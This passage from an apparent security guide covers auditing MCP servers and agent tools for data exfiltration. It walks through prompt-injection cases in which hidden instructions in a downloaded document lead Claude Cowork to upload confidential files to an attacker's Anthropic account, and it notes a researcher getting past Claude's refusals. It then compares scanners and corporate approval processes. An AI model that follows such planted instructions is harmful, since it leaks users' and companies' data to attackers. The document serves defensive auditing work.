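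The host may also keep its own logs. Claude Desktop can export logs and metrics to a collector that an administrator chooses. Anthropic notes that this export bypasses the check against the agent's list of approved domains. An attacker can't redirect the export by changing a tool call, but anyone using that list as an inventory of where data goes would miss the collector.

### Storage that outsiders can reach

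When an agent adds a row to a Slack list, any outside partner who can already open the list can see it, as with a file saved into a shared folder. Inspecting tool calls won't reveal the contents of a file uploaded to Slack, because the agent asks the server for a temporary upload address and sends the file there directly.

Data can leave through a storage service even when the company has shared nothing with outsiders, because the attacker may have an account at the same service.

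### The Claude Cowork case

Rehberger found this route before Cowork existed. By October 2025, Claude's chat product could run code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited network access. The default setting, "Package managers only", let the code reach a short list of approved domains, most of them for downloading software. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the list also included the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. One part of that API, the Files API, stores a file in the Anthropic account whose access key is sent with it.

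An injected agent could therefore upload a user's data to the attacker's account with the attacker's key. Rehberger demonstrated this by having Claude save the user's previous conversation to a file and upload it. Each file could be up to 30 MB, and the agent could send several. Claude often refused at first because the key looked suspicious, but Rehberger eventually got past the refusals.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. By 30 October it had accepted that such flaws were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake. Rehberger had suggested fixing the problem by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's own account.

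In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, which ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the rest of the user's laptop. Two days later the security company PromptArmor showed that the route still worked. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files and uploads a document found online that looks like a guide to analysing property but contains an attacker's hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude uploads the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The file contains financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

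That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, PromptArmor got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to send customer records the same way. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells monitoring of AI vendors, but Anthropic also describes the same sequence.

Cowork's network filter worked as designed. It let the request through because Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to function, was on the allowlist (the list of approved domains). Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now says "capability grant" is a better description. Approving a domain lets the agent use every function available there, including functions nobody considered when adding it to the list. Here, allowing Cowork to reach the model also allowed it to upload files to any Anthropic account.

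Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy, a program that intercepts requests on their way out of the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so requests that use an attacker's key are rejected. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something themselves. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Rehberger had proposed essentially the same restriction in October.

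The proxy protects only one domain. A company that approves a file-storage or code-hosting service may create the same opening, since attackers can have accounts there too, and Rehberger suspected that other domains on Anthropic's default list allowed similar uploads. An auditor also can't rely on Cowork's network settings to restrict an MCP server because, according to Anthropic, an organisation's egress permissions don't apply to MCP servers or to the web search and web fetch tools.

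### When the wrong AI account holds the connection

In the Cowork case, the data ended up in a stranger's account, but data can also end up in an employee's personal account. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* describes how this happens with connectors, Anthropic's name for connections between Claude and MCP servers.

Suppose a company has approved the Slack connector, and an employee adds it while signed in to a personal Claude account. The employee then approves Slack's request to let Claude read company messages. The personal account can now read whatever the connector lets that employee read. Someone with work and personal browser windows open side by side could do this by accident, because Slack's consent screen looks the same in both. The desktop app makes this mistake less likely because it requires the Claude account in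 the browser to match the one in the app, but an employee can still connect a personal account deliberately.

Slack can't show whether a connection belongs to a company Claude account. Anthropic's servers request access to Slack, store the resulting access token and pass on each later call. They identify themselves to Slack in the same way for every Claude customer, and only Anthropic records which Claude account the token belongs to. A company's Slack administrators approve AI applications by a fixed app ID, so approving Claude doesn't limit the approval to company Claude accounts.

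Unlike prompt injection, account confusion needs no attacker or hostile text, so making models better at resisting planted instructions would not prevent it. The agent does what the user asks, and the user is allowed to read the messages, but the company loses control over where the copies go. Employees keep the chat history in their personal account after they leave, and the company's agreement that its data won't be used for training may not cover that account.

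The two problems can also combine. The personal account may have other connectors that the company has never reviewed, and an agent hijacked by prompt injection could send company data through one of them.

Bold Security explains the mechanism convincingly but gives no figures for how often it happens. It also argues that only monitoring on the employee's device, which it sells, can tell the accounts apart. That claim is too strong, because Anthropic offers two controls. *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your enterprise* describes a setting that stops people connecting a work identity, such as a work Gmail account, to a personal Claude account. It requires an Enterprise plan and a verified company domain. *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how the company's network can add a label to requests so that Anthropic blocks any account outside the organisations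 listed in it. This works only for traffic through the company's network, so it would miss a personal laptop at home.

### What to inspect beyond the tool list

An auditor should check each tool for parameters where the model can write text that will leave the company's systems. A tool that takes an order number and builds the web address itself is much safer than one that accepts a complete address, even if both are described as "look up an order". Search terms, file destinations and request headers need the same attention. A parameter that accepts an access key is a particular warning sign, because it may let the model choose whose account the tool uses.

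The auditor also has to find out what the receiving service does with the data after the call succeeds. The service may fetch links to preview them, email a copy to subscribers or sync a folder to a partner's computer. The auditor won't find these side effects in the MCP server's code, so they need to check the service's documentation and settings. To test for link previews, the auditor can post a link to a web server they control and see whether a request arrives.

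The auditor should establish whose account receives the data at each destination. A domain name identifies the company that runs a service, but thousands of unrelated customers may have accounts there. The auditor should ask who owns the storage account, who can read the error reports and which AI account holds the access token. The AI account can differ between two employees using the same approved server, so checking it once during the server review isn't enough.

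## How do auditors find out what a single server can do?

Auditors can list a server's tools in minutes, but finding out where each tool can send data takes longer because it depends on the server's code, the account it uses and how it behaves when it runs. Auditors can save time by starting with the quickest checks and using slower ones only for the questions that remain.

The Google Drive sharing tool described earlier is a useful test case for each method because its behaviour matches its description exactly and an agent hijacked by prompt injection could still misuse it.

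### Reading what the server publishes

The auditor first requests the server's tool list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry includes an input schema, which formally defines the tool's parameters. The schema is often the most informative part because it shows whether a recipient field allows any text or only values from a fixed list. But the server's code may accept values that the schema forbids. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, and the auditor can test whether a server refuses a forbidden address by sending one.

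Auditors can also find a small leak in the schema. A developer can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into a header of the web request, where proxies and other network equipment can read it. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, developers should not mark parameters that hold passwords, access tokens or personal data.

The permissions a server requests are better evidence than descriptions, because the service behind the server enforces them. But permissions are often broad, and one that lets a server edit files may also let it share them. Permissions show the most a server could do, which may be more than its current tools do.

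### MCP's behaviour hints

MCP developers can also attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. Hosts mainly use them to decide whether to ask the user before calling a tool. The table shows the value a host should assume if a hint is missing and the value an honest developer might give the Drive sharing tool.

| Hint | Meaning if true | If missing | Drive sharing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
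| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | True | False, because it only adds a reader |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Probably true |
| Open-world | It deals with an unpredictable range of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Depends on whether the developer counts Drive as "outside" |

These defaults are worst-case assumptions. But many developers leave the hints out, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in a March blog post.

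A malicious developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore warns that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on such hints from an untrusted server. While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a host could use information it couldn't trust. Under the specification, each host decides how much weight to give the hints.

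Most hosts trust a server once someone has installed it, so when a company adds a server to its marketplace, hosts may act on hints that nobody has checked. Before approving a server, the auditor should compare each hint with what the tool does.

Even accurate hints can fail to show that a tool can expose data. The Drive sharing tool deletes nothing, so its developer can truthfully mark it as non-destructive, and a host that asks for user approval only before running destructive tools would run it without asking. A developer can also truthfully mark a web fetch tool as read-only, although it can send data out. The open-world hint comes closest to warning of exfiltration, but it doesn't distinguish reading outside content from sending data to an outsider.

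Five proposals for new hints or closely related features were open in March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the hints in the July version.

The auditor also needs to read the descriptions for hidden instructions to the model, because code analysis won't find them. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, built a screening tool that checks both descriptions and code. Among servers from four public registries, it found 833 with exploitable flaws in their code and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions.

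### Matching known patterns

Pattern matching searches descriptions or code for words and phrases associated with risky behaviour. It is fast and needs no test environment, but it often flags harmless text.

Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran Cisco's mcp-scanner on 33 servers with a total of 433 tools. The scanner compared the tools' descriptions with its patterns and raised 27 flags across 10 servers. Eight were for prompt injection, and in all eight the text was an ordinary instruction to call one tool before another. Cankurt considered six of the 27 flags genuine, but the article also lists one of those six, for a database query tool, as a false positive. Either way, about 80% of the flags were false alarms by Cankurt's standard.

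That standard is too strict for an exfiltration audit. Ten of the rejected flags concerned browser-control tools, mostly for intended functions such as opening web pages and running JavaScript. Cankurt counted them as false alarms because they didn't point to hidden flaws. But a tool that can open any web page can also send data out, so an auditor would want to keep some of those flags.

Auditors can apply the same approach to code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a toolkit released in March that searches Python code and tool descriptions. Its rulebook groups risky capabilities into families, such as running commands, writing files and making outbound connections, and gives each family its own keywords, patterns and severity weight. For example, a call to a Python function that starts another program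 counts as evidence of running commands.

The toolkit assigns a confidence value to each capability it finds and combines the weighted values into a risk score out of 100. It then converts the score to a rating of low, medium, high or critical and suggests precautions, such as restricting the server's network access. It was tested on a purpose-built malicious tool that ran commands, used files and made network connections. It found all three capabilities in under two seconds, but gave the tool a score of 42.5, which is only a medium rating.

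Huang and colleagues also tested the toolkit on MCPTox, a benchmark based on 45 real servers. It covers tool-poisoning attacks, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions. The toolkit flagged 367 of 491 samples, or 74.7%. The researchers also report a 100% detection rate, but that excludes the other 124 samples, which contained no explicit sign of a risky capability. Because the toolkit searches for such signs, the 100% mostly shows that it finds what its rules describe. The 74.7% is the figure to use when estimating how many attacks it would miss.

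Even that figure may overstate detection, because a flag doesn't mean the toolkit recognised the attack. Of its 663 capability findings, the largest group, 179, concerned writing files, and only 47 concerned outbound connections. The toolkit rated 92.3% of the samples low risk and the rest medium, so a company that blocked only high-risk tools would have blocked none of them.

Pattern matching might report that the Drive sharing tool makes an outbound connection, but the auditor would learn little from this because every server that works with a cloud service makes such connections. A developer can also hide a connection by disguising the code so that it matches no pattern, a weakness that Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

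### Following data through the code

Taint analysis can show whether a value supplied by the model reaches a particular operation. The analyst marks where untrusted data enters the program and which operations would be dangerous if they received it. The analysis tool traces the data through assignments and function calls, and reports any path to a dangerous operation that lacks an adequate check.

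General-purpose analysers work poorly on MCP servers because developers connect tools to code in many different ways. An analyser may not recognise the function that handles a tool call, which leaves it without a starting point for its trace. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) addresses this with MCP-BiFlow, an analyser published in May that first matches each tool with the code that handles it.

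MCP-BiFlow then traces data in two directions. It follows the model's arguments towards operations such as running a command or requesting a web page, and it follows outside content towards the results that the tool returns to the model. The second direction helps auditors find where an attacker's text could reach the agent. MCP-BiFlow uses fixed rules for most of the analysis and a language model for cases where the code alone leaves doubt.

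MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 publicly known flaws in MCP servers. CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, found 1 with its default rules. Two other general code scanners, Semgrep and Snyk Code, found 8 and 10. MCPScan, a scanner made for MCP servers, found 11, though at least 6 of the 32 flaws were of kinds it was not built to detect. The test included no safe servers, so it did not measure how often each tool raises false alarms.

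Hou and colleagues ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 public code repositories and got 549 groups of possible flaws. They reviewed these manually and confirmed 118 dangerous paths in 87 servers. Of the 118 paths, 111 allowed an attacker to run code, 5 allowed unsafe database queries, and only 2 involved outbound requests to an address that an attacker could influence.

Those two cases provide almost no evidence of how many servers can send data out. In the first round of review, the researchers rejected 53 groups because the destination was fixed or set by an administrator, and another 122 because user input didn't control the destination. Those criteria suit a search for flaws that let an attacker redirect a request, but they could exclude servers that can send data out. For example, the Drive sharing tool always contacts Google, and the attacker only needs to choose the email address inside the request.

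The same filter could miss a malicious server that sends a copy of every document to a fixed address in its code. Hou and colleagues exclude such servers by assuming that developers are honest. An auditor can't assume that of an unknown developer, and should list fixed destinations as well as those a caller can change.

### Asking a language model

A language model can read a tool's description for meaning, so it could recognise that "add collaborator" gives someone access to data even if no rule mentions either word. It could also distinguish an instruction to call one tool before another from an attempt to hijack the agent. But a model given only the description has to rely on the developer's account of what the tool does.

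*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 260 servers, half with known flaws and half without. It used Cisco's scanner again, this time with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judging the descriptions and other server information. The scanner flagged only 35 of the 130 flawed servers, along with 32 of the 130 clean ones.

Many of the missed flaws were in code that the model was not given. A newer model might assess the descriptions better, but it would still lack the code. Many of the false alarms were about tools with legitimate but powerful functions. An auditor looking for ways data could leave the organisation might want to examine those servers anyway, as with Cankurt's browser tools.

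Giving the model short pieces of code works better. When Hou and colleagues removed the step in which a language model helped identify attacker-controlled data, confirmed findings in their review set fell from 424 to 324. Removing a second step, in which the model judged whether checks in the code made a path safe, lost no confirmed findings but left reviewers with 66 more unresolved cases.

An auditor could give a model the relevant code for each tool and ask it the four questions in the recipient test. The model should not be able to access company data or approve the server, because the server's developer wrote the text the model reads and could have included instructions to it. A person should also check the code behind each answer, starting with the tools the model classified as harmless.

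The results also depend on which model is used. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan and score attacks on the flawed servers, their system triggered flaws in at most 2 of the 130, because the model refused most of the work. With GPT-5.4-mini in the same roles, it triggered flaws in up to 88. A model is less likely to refuse to classify tools than to write attacks, but an automated audit must still record a refusal as an unfinished check, not a pass.

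### Running the server

Dynamic analysis can reveal behaviour that an auditor missed in the code. The toolkit from Huang and colleagues runs the server in a container, an isolated environment on a Linux computer, and sends hostile inputs to the server's tools. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the commands the server runs, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. The toolkit turns these records into a risk score.

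Huang and colleagues tested the toolkit's static and dynamic analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis detected both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it doesn't yet support JavaScript. Dynamic analysis detected all nine, because its monitor records what a program does regardless of its language.

The 9 out of 9 result is weaker evidence than it seems. Five servers with different problems all scored exactly 60.7. Two had prompt-injection weaknesses, one had malicious tools, one had a name resembling another server's, and one used outdated packages. An outdated package and a malicious tool have little in common, so the monitor was probably recording something that all five servers did, such as opening files and connections when they started. The researchers reported no dynamic test of a harmless server, which might have received a similar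 score.

An auditor can test whether a server leaks data by running it with a test account full of invented documents, each containing a different made-up phrase. The auditor calls every tool with ordinary inputs, and with some that cause errors, while recording all outgoing traffic. If one of the phrases turns up in a request to, for example, an analytics company, the auditor knows which document the data came from and where it went.

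This could expose the undisclosed error reports described earlier, even if the developer didn't know about them. But the kernel monitor may show only the destination of an encrypted connection, so the auditor also needs a proxy that can decrypt the test traffic. Searching for the phrases can miss data that the server has encoded or split, so an unexpected destination needs an explanation even if no phrase appears.

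The test also covers only what happens while the auditor is watching. A malicious server could wait a week before sending anything, or send nothing when it detects a test environment. If the server runs on the developer's computers, the auditor can record what the company sends to the server but not what the server passes on to others. For that, the auditor has to rely on the developer's contract and documents.

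VIPER-MCP, published in May 2026, combines taint analysis with tests on a running server. It uses CodeQL to find paths from a tool's parameters to dangerous operations, and works out which tool leads to each path. It then connects the server to an agent and sends requests meant to make the agent use that tool. Small recording programs show whether the attacker's value reached the dangerous operation. If it didn't, the system revises the request and tries again.

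VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown flaws across 39,884 public repositories and confirmed each by producing a visible effect on a running server. In a sample of 500 servers, it took about 15 minutes per server on average, mostly to test the server while it ran. That is fast enough for a company to test every server before approving it, if it can get the server running. Some servers depend on outside services that may be unavailable during a test.

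### Comparing scanners on the same servers

Two of the studies compared several tools on the same servers.

| Comparison | Tool | Flawed cases detected | Clean servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | CodeQL, default rules | 1 of 32 | Not tested |
| | Semgrep | 8 of 32 | Not tested |
| | Snyk Code | 10 of 32 | Not tested |
| | MCPScan | 11 of 32 | Not tested |
| | MCP-BiFlow | 30 of 32 | Not tested |
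| Sun and colleagues | Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |
| | MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| | VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |

MCPSafetyScanner uses several AI agents to probe a running server without first analysing its code. It often failed to reach the faulty code and often treated ordinary file access as evidence of an attack.

In both studies, the researchers' own tool did best. VIPER-MCP had a particular advantage, because it had already found 67 of the 130 flawed servers itself. It missed ten, all with types of flaw that it doesn't look for, so these were presumably among the 63 that other people had found. If so, it caught 53 of those 63, or 84%, which is still far above the other two tools' overall results.

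Cankurt's comparison is more useful for choosing which scanners to combine. Mcp-scan, from Invariant Labs, looks for changes in tool definitions and clashing tool names, among other things. It reported 37 findings on the same 33 servers, and 33 of those findings were changed definitions, mostly harmless. A third scanner, mcp-audit, looks for setup problems such as missing login checks. It reported that 7 of 10 remote servers required no login, and Cankurt confirmed that 4 were open to anyone.

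The maintainer of mcp-audit had asked Cankurt to look at the tool, but Cankurt reports receiving no payment and recorded the tool's mistakes, including a warning that an official MCP example server might be an impostor with a similar name. Because the scanners check different things and Cankurt tested them on partly different servers, their totals can't be ranked. A company that ran only one of them would miss whole categories of problem.

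### Finding features that work as intended

VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on the 130 clean servers in Sun and colleagues' test, but some of those servers might still be able to leak data. Sun and colleagues don't count tools that developers designed for powerful operations as flaws, and their system doesn't cover the disclosure of confidential information. A clean server could therefore have a working sharing tool, and if VIPER-MCP passed the Drive sharing tool, that would count as a correct answer.

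An injected agent may also be able to misuse a sharing tool more easily than it can exploit the flaws VIPER-MCP looks for. Agents often corrected or removed the strange-looking text needed to exploit a flaw, so VIPER-MCP sometimes needed many attempts to get it through unchanged. An outsider's email address looks normal and is a valid value for a sharing tool, so the agent has no reason to correct it.

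Auditors can adapt the same methods to search for features. In taint analysis, they can mark the recipient field of a sharing request as the sensitive operation, even though the request always goes to the same company. The software can then show whether the recipient's address comes from the model or from a setting that only an administrator can change. The analysis needs custom rules for each document, mail or chat service, but these can improve the results considerably. CodeQL found 1 of 32 flaws with its default rules, while VIPER-MCP did much better by combining CodeQL with custom rules and running tests.

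None of these four studies measured how well a tool finds working features that can expose data, so a company should test its own method before relying on it. It can start with a small set of servers whose outbound tools (those that share, send or publish data) it already knows, plus some servers that have none. The number of known outbound tools the method misses is more useful than a scanner's published detection rate for software flaws.

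A test of the running server should also include an account outside the company. The auditor uses the tool to share a marked fake document with that account, then signs in to the account and tries to open the document. Recording the server's network traffic isn't enough, because the outsider's download won't appear in it. The auditor should repeat the test with a public link, a group that has outside members and a folder that outsiders can already open.

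This test covers the document service's settings as well as the server's code. If the service refuses the outside account, the auditor should find out which setting blocked it and whether that setting applies to every employee who will use the server. Otherwise, a restricted trial account could pass the test even though employees in the finance department, for example, can still use the server to send data out.

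## How does a company decide what enters its internal marketplace?

An audit can establish that a server has a working sharing tool, but someone still has to decide whether the tool is useful enough to staff to justify the risk, and the company needs a record of what that person approved. Many companies have neither a person making these decisions nor a record of them. Microsoft's public guidance on MCP places most organisations in an early phase in which teams try out servers on their own, without a central approval process.

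In February 2026, Microsoft described the process it uses for its own staff and agents, in enough detail to follow one server through it.

### A server's path through Microsoft's review

The server's owner first declares what its tools do, which categories of data they handle and export, how callers sign in and what permissions they have, and where the server runs. Microsoft calls the approved version of this declaration a contract, and later checks compare the server with it.

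For exfiltration, the entry about exports matters most. Microsoft doesn't define the word, so an owner might take it to mean only file downloads and leave out a tool that invites readers. The published list also has no entry for outside content, so a reviewer would have to ask separately whether strangers can write any of the text the server returns.

Static checks come next. The server's manifest, a file describing the server and its tools, must match the contract, and any action with side effects must require the user's consent. Access tokens must expire quickly and carry only the permissions the server needs. The owner must also supply a software bill of materials (a list of the program's components), keep those components up to date and keep credentials out of the code.

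Microsoft then connects to the server as an agent's host would. It saves a copy of the tool metadata and compares it with the contract, tries prompt injection and tool poisoning, and checks that a consent prompt appears before destructive actions. It also confirms that the server receives only the parts of the conversation it needs, can contact only approved hosts, and can handle heavy load.

These tests should catch a server that sends documents to an unlisted address, but they could miss the Google Drive sharing tool because it contacts only Google and counts as non-destructive under MCP's definition. Microsoft's default consent prompt covers writes, deletions and configuration changes, which should include sharing, but Microsoft's description of the test mentions only destructive actions. A company that copies this process should specifically include a sharing call in its tests.

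The server enters the catalogue only after it passes a security review, a privacy review and Microsoft's responsible AI review, which covers matters such as fairness and safety. The owner must also write instructions for handling failures and put someone on call. Microsoft then creates a registry entry with a fixed copy of the approved tool descriptions, so that hosts can compare them with the server's current descriptions each time they connect.

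Staff who build agents choose servers from this catalogue. In Microsoft's example, a customer support team wanted an agent to look up case histories. The team picked an approved connector in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little code, and had a first version working before lunch. Builders who want to use riskier servers have to work in other environments, which require a named owner and further reviews.

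### Finding servers that nobody registered

A review covers only the servers that people submit. Microsoft wants to find the rest by combining evidence from several sources. Monitoring software on staff computers can detect a server that a developer runs on a laptop. Code repositories and automated build systems can reveal a server before its release. Programming tools hold lists of the extensions and server addresses their users have set up. The company's API gateway, a checkpoint for traffic to remote servers, shows which approved servers are in use.

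No single source shows every server in use. The gateway doesn't detect servers that bypass it, and a repository doesn't show whether anyone runs the code. Microsoft therefore gives each server, tool and owner a stable ID so that it can recognise the same server on a laptop and in a repository.

Microsoft then scores each server's exposure based on the data the server touches, the permissions it requests, its egress rules and its history of changes. Reviewers look at the highest-scoring servers first. Microsoft publishes neither the formula nor an example. Depending on the weights, a document server with a sharing tool could score too low, because a rule that lets it contact only the document service looks strict, even though the tool could still share documents with outsiders through that service.

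Microsoft's *MCP09*, a guidance page for customers of its Azure cloud, describes an invented case in which a team puts an MCP server on the internet without a login for a conference demo, then forgets about it. Three months later an outsider finds the server, which holds credentials for internal databases. Azure customers can block new deployments that lack tags for approval, an owner and a review date, and can search regularly for existing servers without them. Requiring tags would stop a forgetful team, but a team could still get past the check by marking its own server as approved, unless the company controls who can set that tag.

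Cloud rules also don't apply to a server on someone's laptop, but a company can restrict the agent that connects to it. According to the documentation for goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, users can install any MCP server unless administrators publish a list of permitted extensions, in which case users can install only those.

### What Microsoft has in place and what it plans

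Microsoft describes some of these controls as current practice and others as goals.

| Part of the programme | Current practice | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Declaration, static checks, tests and reviews before a server enters the catalogue | Stronger injection tests and automatic egress checks before submission |
| Gateway | Recommended for every remote server | A single screen for approving, monitoring and pausing servers |
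| Inventory | A catalogue with an owner and an approval record for each server | Automatic discovery, including on staff computers |
| Unregistered servers | A message telling the user how to register the server | Automatic notice to the likely owner, with calls blocked until a review |
| Logging | An ID that follows each tool call | Full records of calls, data access and authorisation decisions |

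The account isn't always consistent about what is already in place and what is only recommended or planned. It only recommends the gateway for remote servers, but then says there are no direct calls or blind spots. It also partly credits data from staff computers for a decline in unregistered servers, but elsewhere describes that data as part of a "goal state".

Microsoft doesn't publish how many servers it has reviewed or rejected, how many unregistered servers it has found, or how many leaks it has prevented. Its account shows what a large company considers worth checking, but provides little evidence of how well the checks work.

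### How other companies make the decision

DoorDash, the delivery company, approves individual tools. *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) describes a gateway between the company's agents and more than 200 MCP servers. When a team registers a server, the gateway fetches its full tool list and the team selects which tools to expose. The team then adds an owner, a sign-in method and an access policy, and groups the tools into bundles for specific kinds of work. A bundle for developers might contain a few tools each from GitHub, the ticket system and the monitoring system.

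This suits an exfiltration audit because the company can accept a server's forty harmless tools and leave out the one that creates public links. The gateway applies its policy when it lists tools and again when an agent calls one, so an agent can't use a hidden tool just by knowing its name. The policy can also give some callers a read-only version of a tool and others a version that can make changes.

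Registering a server at DoorDash takes minutes. Kodwani and Vlasov argue that teams will go around a process that isn't self-service, and they are probably right. But such quick registration leaves little time for tests like Microsoft's, and the steps they list include no separate security review. In July 2026, DoorDash was still planning automatic checks for risky tool descriptions. The gateway handles millions of calls a week, so staff clearly use it, but DoorDash doesn't report how many tools it has turned down.

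Uber had more than 10,000 internal services to connect. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, a summary of a talk by two of Uber's AI managers, a language model converts the services' interface definitions into tool descriptions, and each service's owner decides which tools to expose. Every change becomes a pull request and must go through a security scan before release. The scan can catch an accidentally exposed function, but the scanner tests showed that a clean result is little evidence that a feature working as intended is safe.

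Uber also strips personal information from tool results and blocks write operations on critical services. Removing names and phone numbers limits what an injected agent can collect, but it doesn't protect a confidential bid or acquisition plan that contains neither. People who build agents at Uber can fix the value of a tool's parameter so that the model doesn't have to guess it. Uber presents this as a way to make agents more reliable, but fixing a message's recipient would also prevent an injected agent from sending it to someone else.

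Block's main safeguard was to write its own servers. *MCP in the Enterprise* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company's engineers wrote every MCP server it used internally, including those for Slack and Google Drive. Some of these servers worked only with approved language models or restricted the sharing of their results with other systems. Even so, *Agent Guardrails and Controls* (Block, 2026) explains that Block's earlier security advice left out prompt injection attacks carried out by MCP servers because its security team had nothing helpful to offer at the time.

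### Servers that a company's own staff wrote

Uber applies stricter rules to outside companies' servers than to its own, because vendors have different standards for handling data. The distinction is reasonable for data a vendor will store, and a company's own developers are less likely to write malware. But it does much less to protect against prompt injection. Block's engineers wrote its Slack server, but a guest or a partner company may have written the messages the server returns. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) considers three types of adversary, including attackers who plant instructions in otherwise legitimate data.

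An internal server can also remove a safeguard that existed only by accident. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, Rosenzweig, Virulkar and colleagues (2025), who work on security at Block, advise treating an agent as an unpredictable client that may call any available tool. They are particularly concerned about systems that developers built for a single client, such as a mobile app.

Suppose a company's reporting software lets employees send a report only to colleagues they pick from a menu, but the API behind the menu accepts any email address. Employees can't send a report to an outsider by mistake, so nobody has noticed the gap. Once a developer puts an MCP server in front of that API, a prompt injection can make an agent send reports to an attacker's address. The developer may also have given the server a service account that can read every department's reports, because that account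 was already available.

Companies can easily overlook MCP servers. Microsoft's guidance on approval policies lists three routes by which they reach a customer's agents: through Microsoft's own catalogue, from outside software companies and from internal development teams. None of these routes requires a security review by default.

Reviewing an internal server can take less time than reviewing an outside one. The company has the source code and knows the author, so it can get answers and fixes quickly and spend less effort looking for malware. But the auditor still needs to ask the same questions about recipients, outside content and permissions.

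### The rules for Anthropic's connector directory

A company that takes servers from a vendor's directory should find out what the vendor checked. Anthropic automatically scans each submission to its directory and lists it as a Community connector by default. It may then select especially useful connectors for Verified review, in which a person tests each tool. The tools run the same way under either label, so an administrator who allows the whole directory may be allowing connectors that no reviewer has tested.

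Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both requests that only read data and requests that change it. Developers have to provide separate tools, ideally one each for creating, updating and deleting. This is Anthropic's most useful rule for companies because it lets an administrator allow the reading tool and block the rest.

Each tool also needs a title and a hint marking it as read-only or destructive. Missing hints account for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's answers to developers' questions. The Anthropic checklist requires the destructive hint on any tool that modifies or deletes data, which is broader than the protocol's definition. It doesn't specify whether sharing a file with a new reader counts as modifying data.

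Anthropic's directory policy bars software from collecting conversation data it doesn't need, even for logs, and from reading Claude's memory or chat history. Tool descriptions must match what the tools do and can't contain hidden instructions. Developers must supply a test account with sample data and confirm that they own or control the addresses their software connects to. The policy excludes connectors that transfer money but not those that send email or share files, so a document server that can share any file with any address could meet every rule.

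A connector can declare websites whose links open without a confirmation prompt. A company should ask for that list because a link can carry data out. Under its 2025 directory terms, Anthropic had developers authorise it to run security tests on their servers. A company buying access to a remote server could ask for the same right in its contract.

### What OWASP asks a reviewer to check

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, has an MCP Top 10 in beta. The list includes permissions that grow over time, servers outside the company's security oversight, and private information that passes from one user or task to another. These are useful headings for a review, but most companies will need more specific tests.

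The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) more directly addresses what a marketplace should accept. According to SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate*, an article produced with OWASP, the guide's main principles are understanding a server's privileges, restricting and validating its behaviour, and monitoring it while it runs.

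The article also shows why a reviewer should ask who hosts a server. Smithery, which runs MCP servers for other developers, had a flaw in its build system that could have let an attacker obtain a token with broad control over more than 3,000 hosted servers. A careful review of the code of one of those servers would have given no reason to suspect the flaw.

OWASP followed this with a guide for server developers in February 2026, according to Cyber Compliance Watch. FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist* covers the guide's minimum checklist in 15 items. Among other things, servers must check short-lived tokens on every call, keep users' data separate, accept only signed tool definitions and run in containers with restricted network access.

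One item forbids a server from passing the employee's token on to another service, such as a document service. The server can instead exchange it for a new token that carries the employee's permissions, or use its own credentials. Both options satisfy the item, but an agent compromised by prompt injection can reach only the employee's files with the exchanged token, whereas it may be able to reach everyone's with the server's credentials.

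FlowHunt, which sells MCP security audits, has a 15-item checklist and recommends blocking a server that fails the items on sign-in or on separating users. It would let a company accept other failures temporarily, with a documented deadline, so a server could go live even if its tools don't do what their descriptions claim, or if it can contact any address on the internet. An auditor concerned with exfiltration should treat both as reasons to block the server. None of the items covers whether a correctly working tool can show data to an outsider, so the auditor has to add that check.

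The guide behind the Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* requires companies to deny new capabilities by default. In a marketplace, this would mean a new tool stays off until someone reviews it, even if its server is already approved.

### Reviewing a document server

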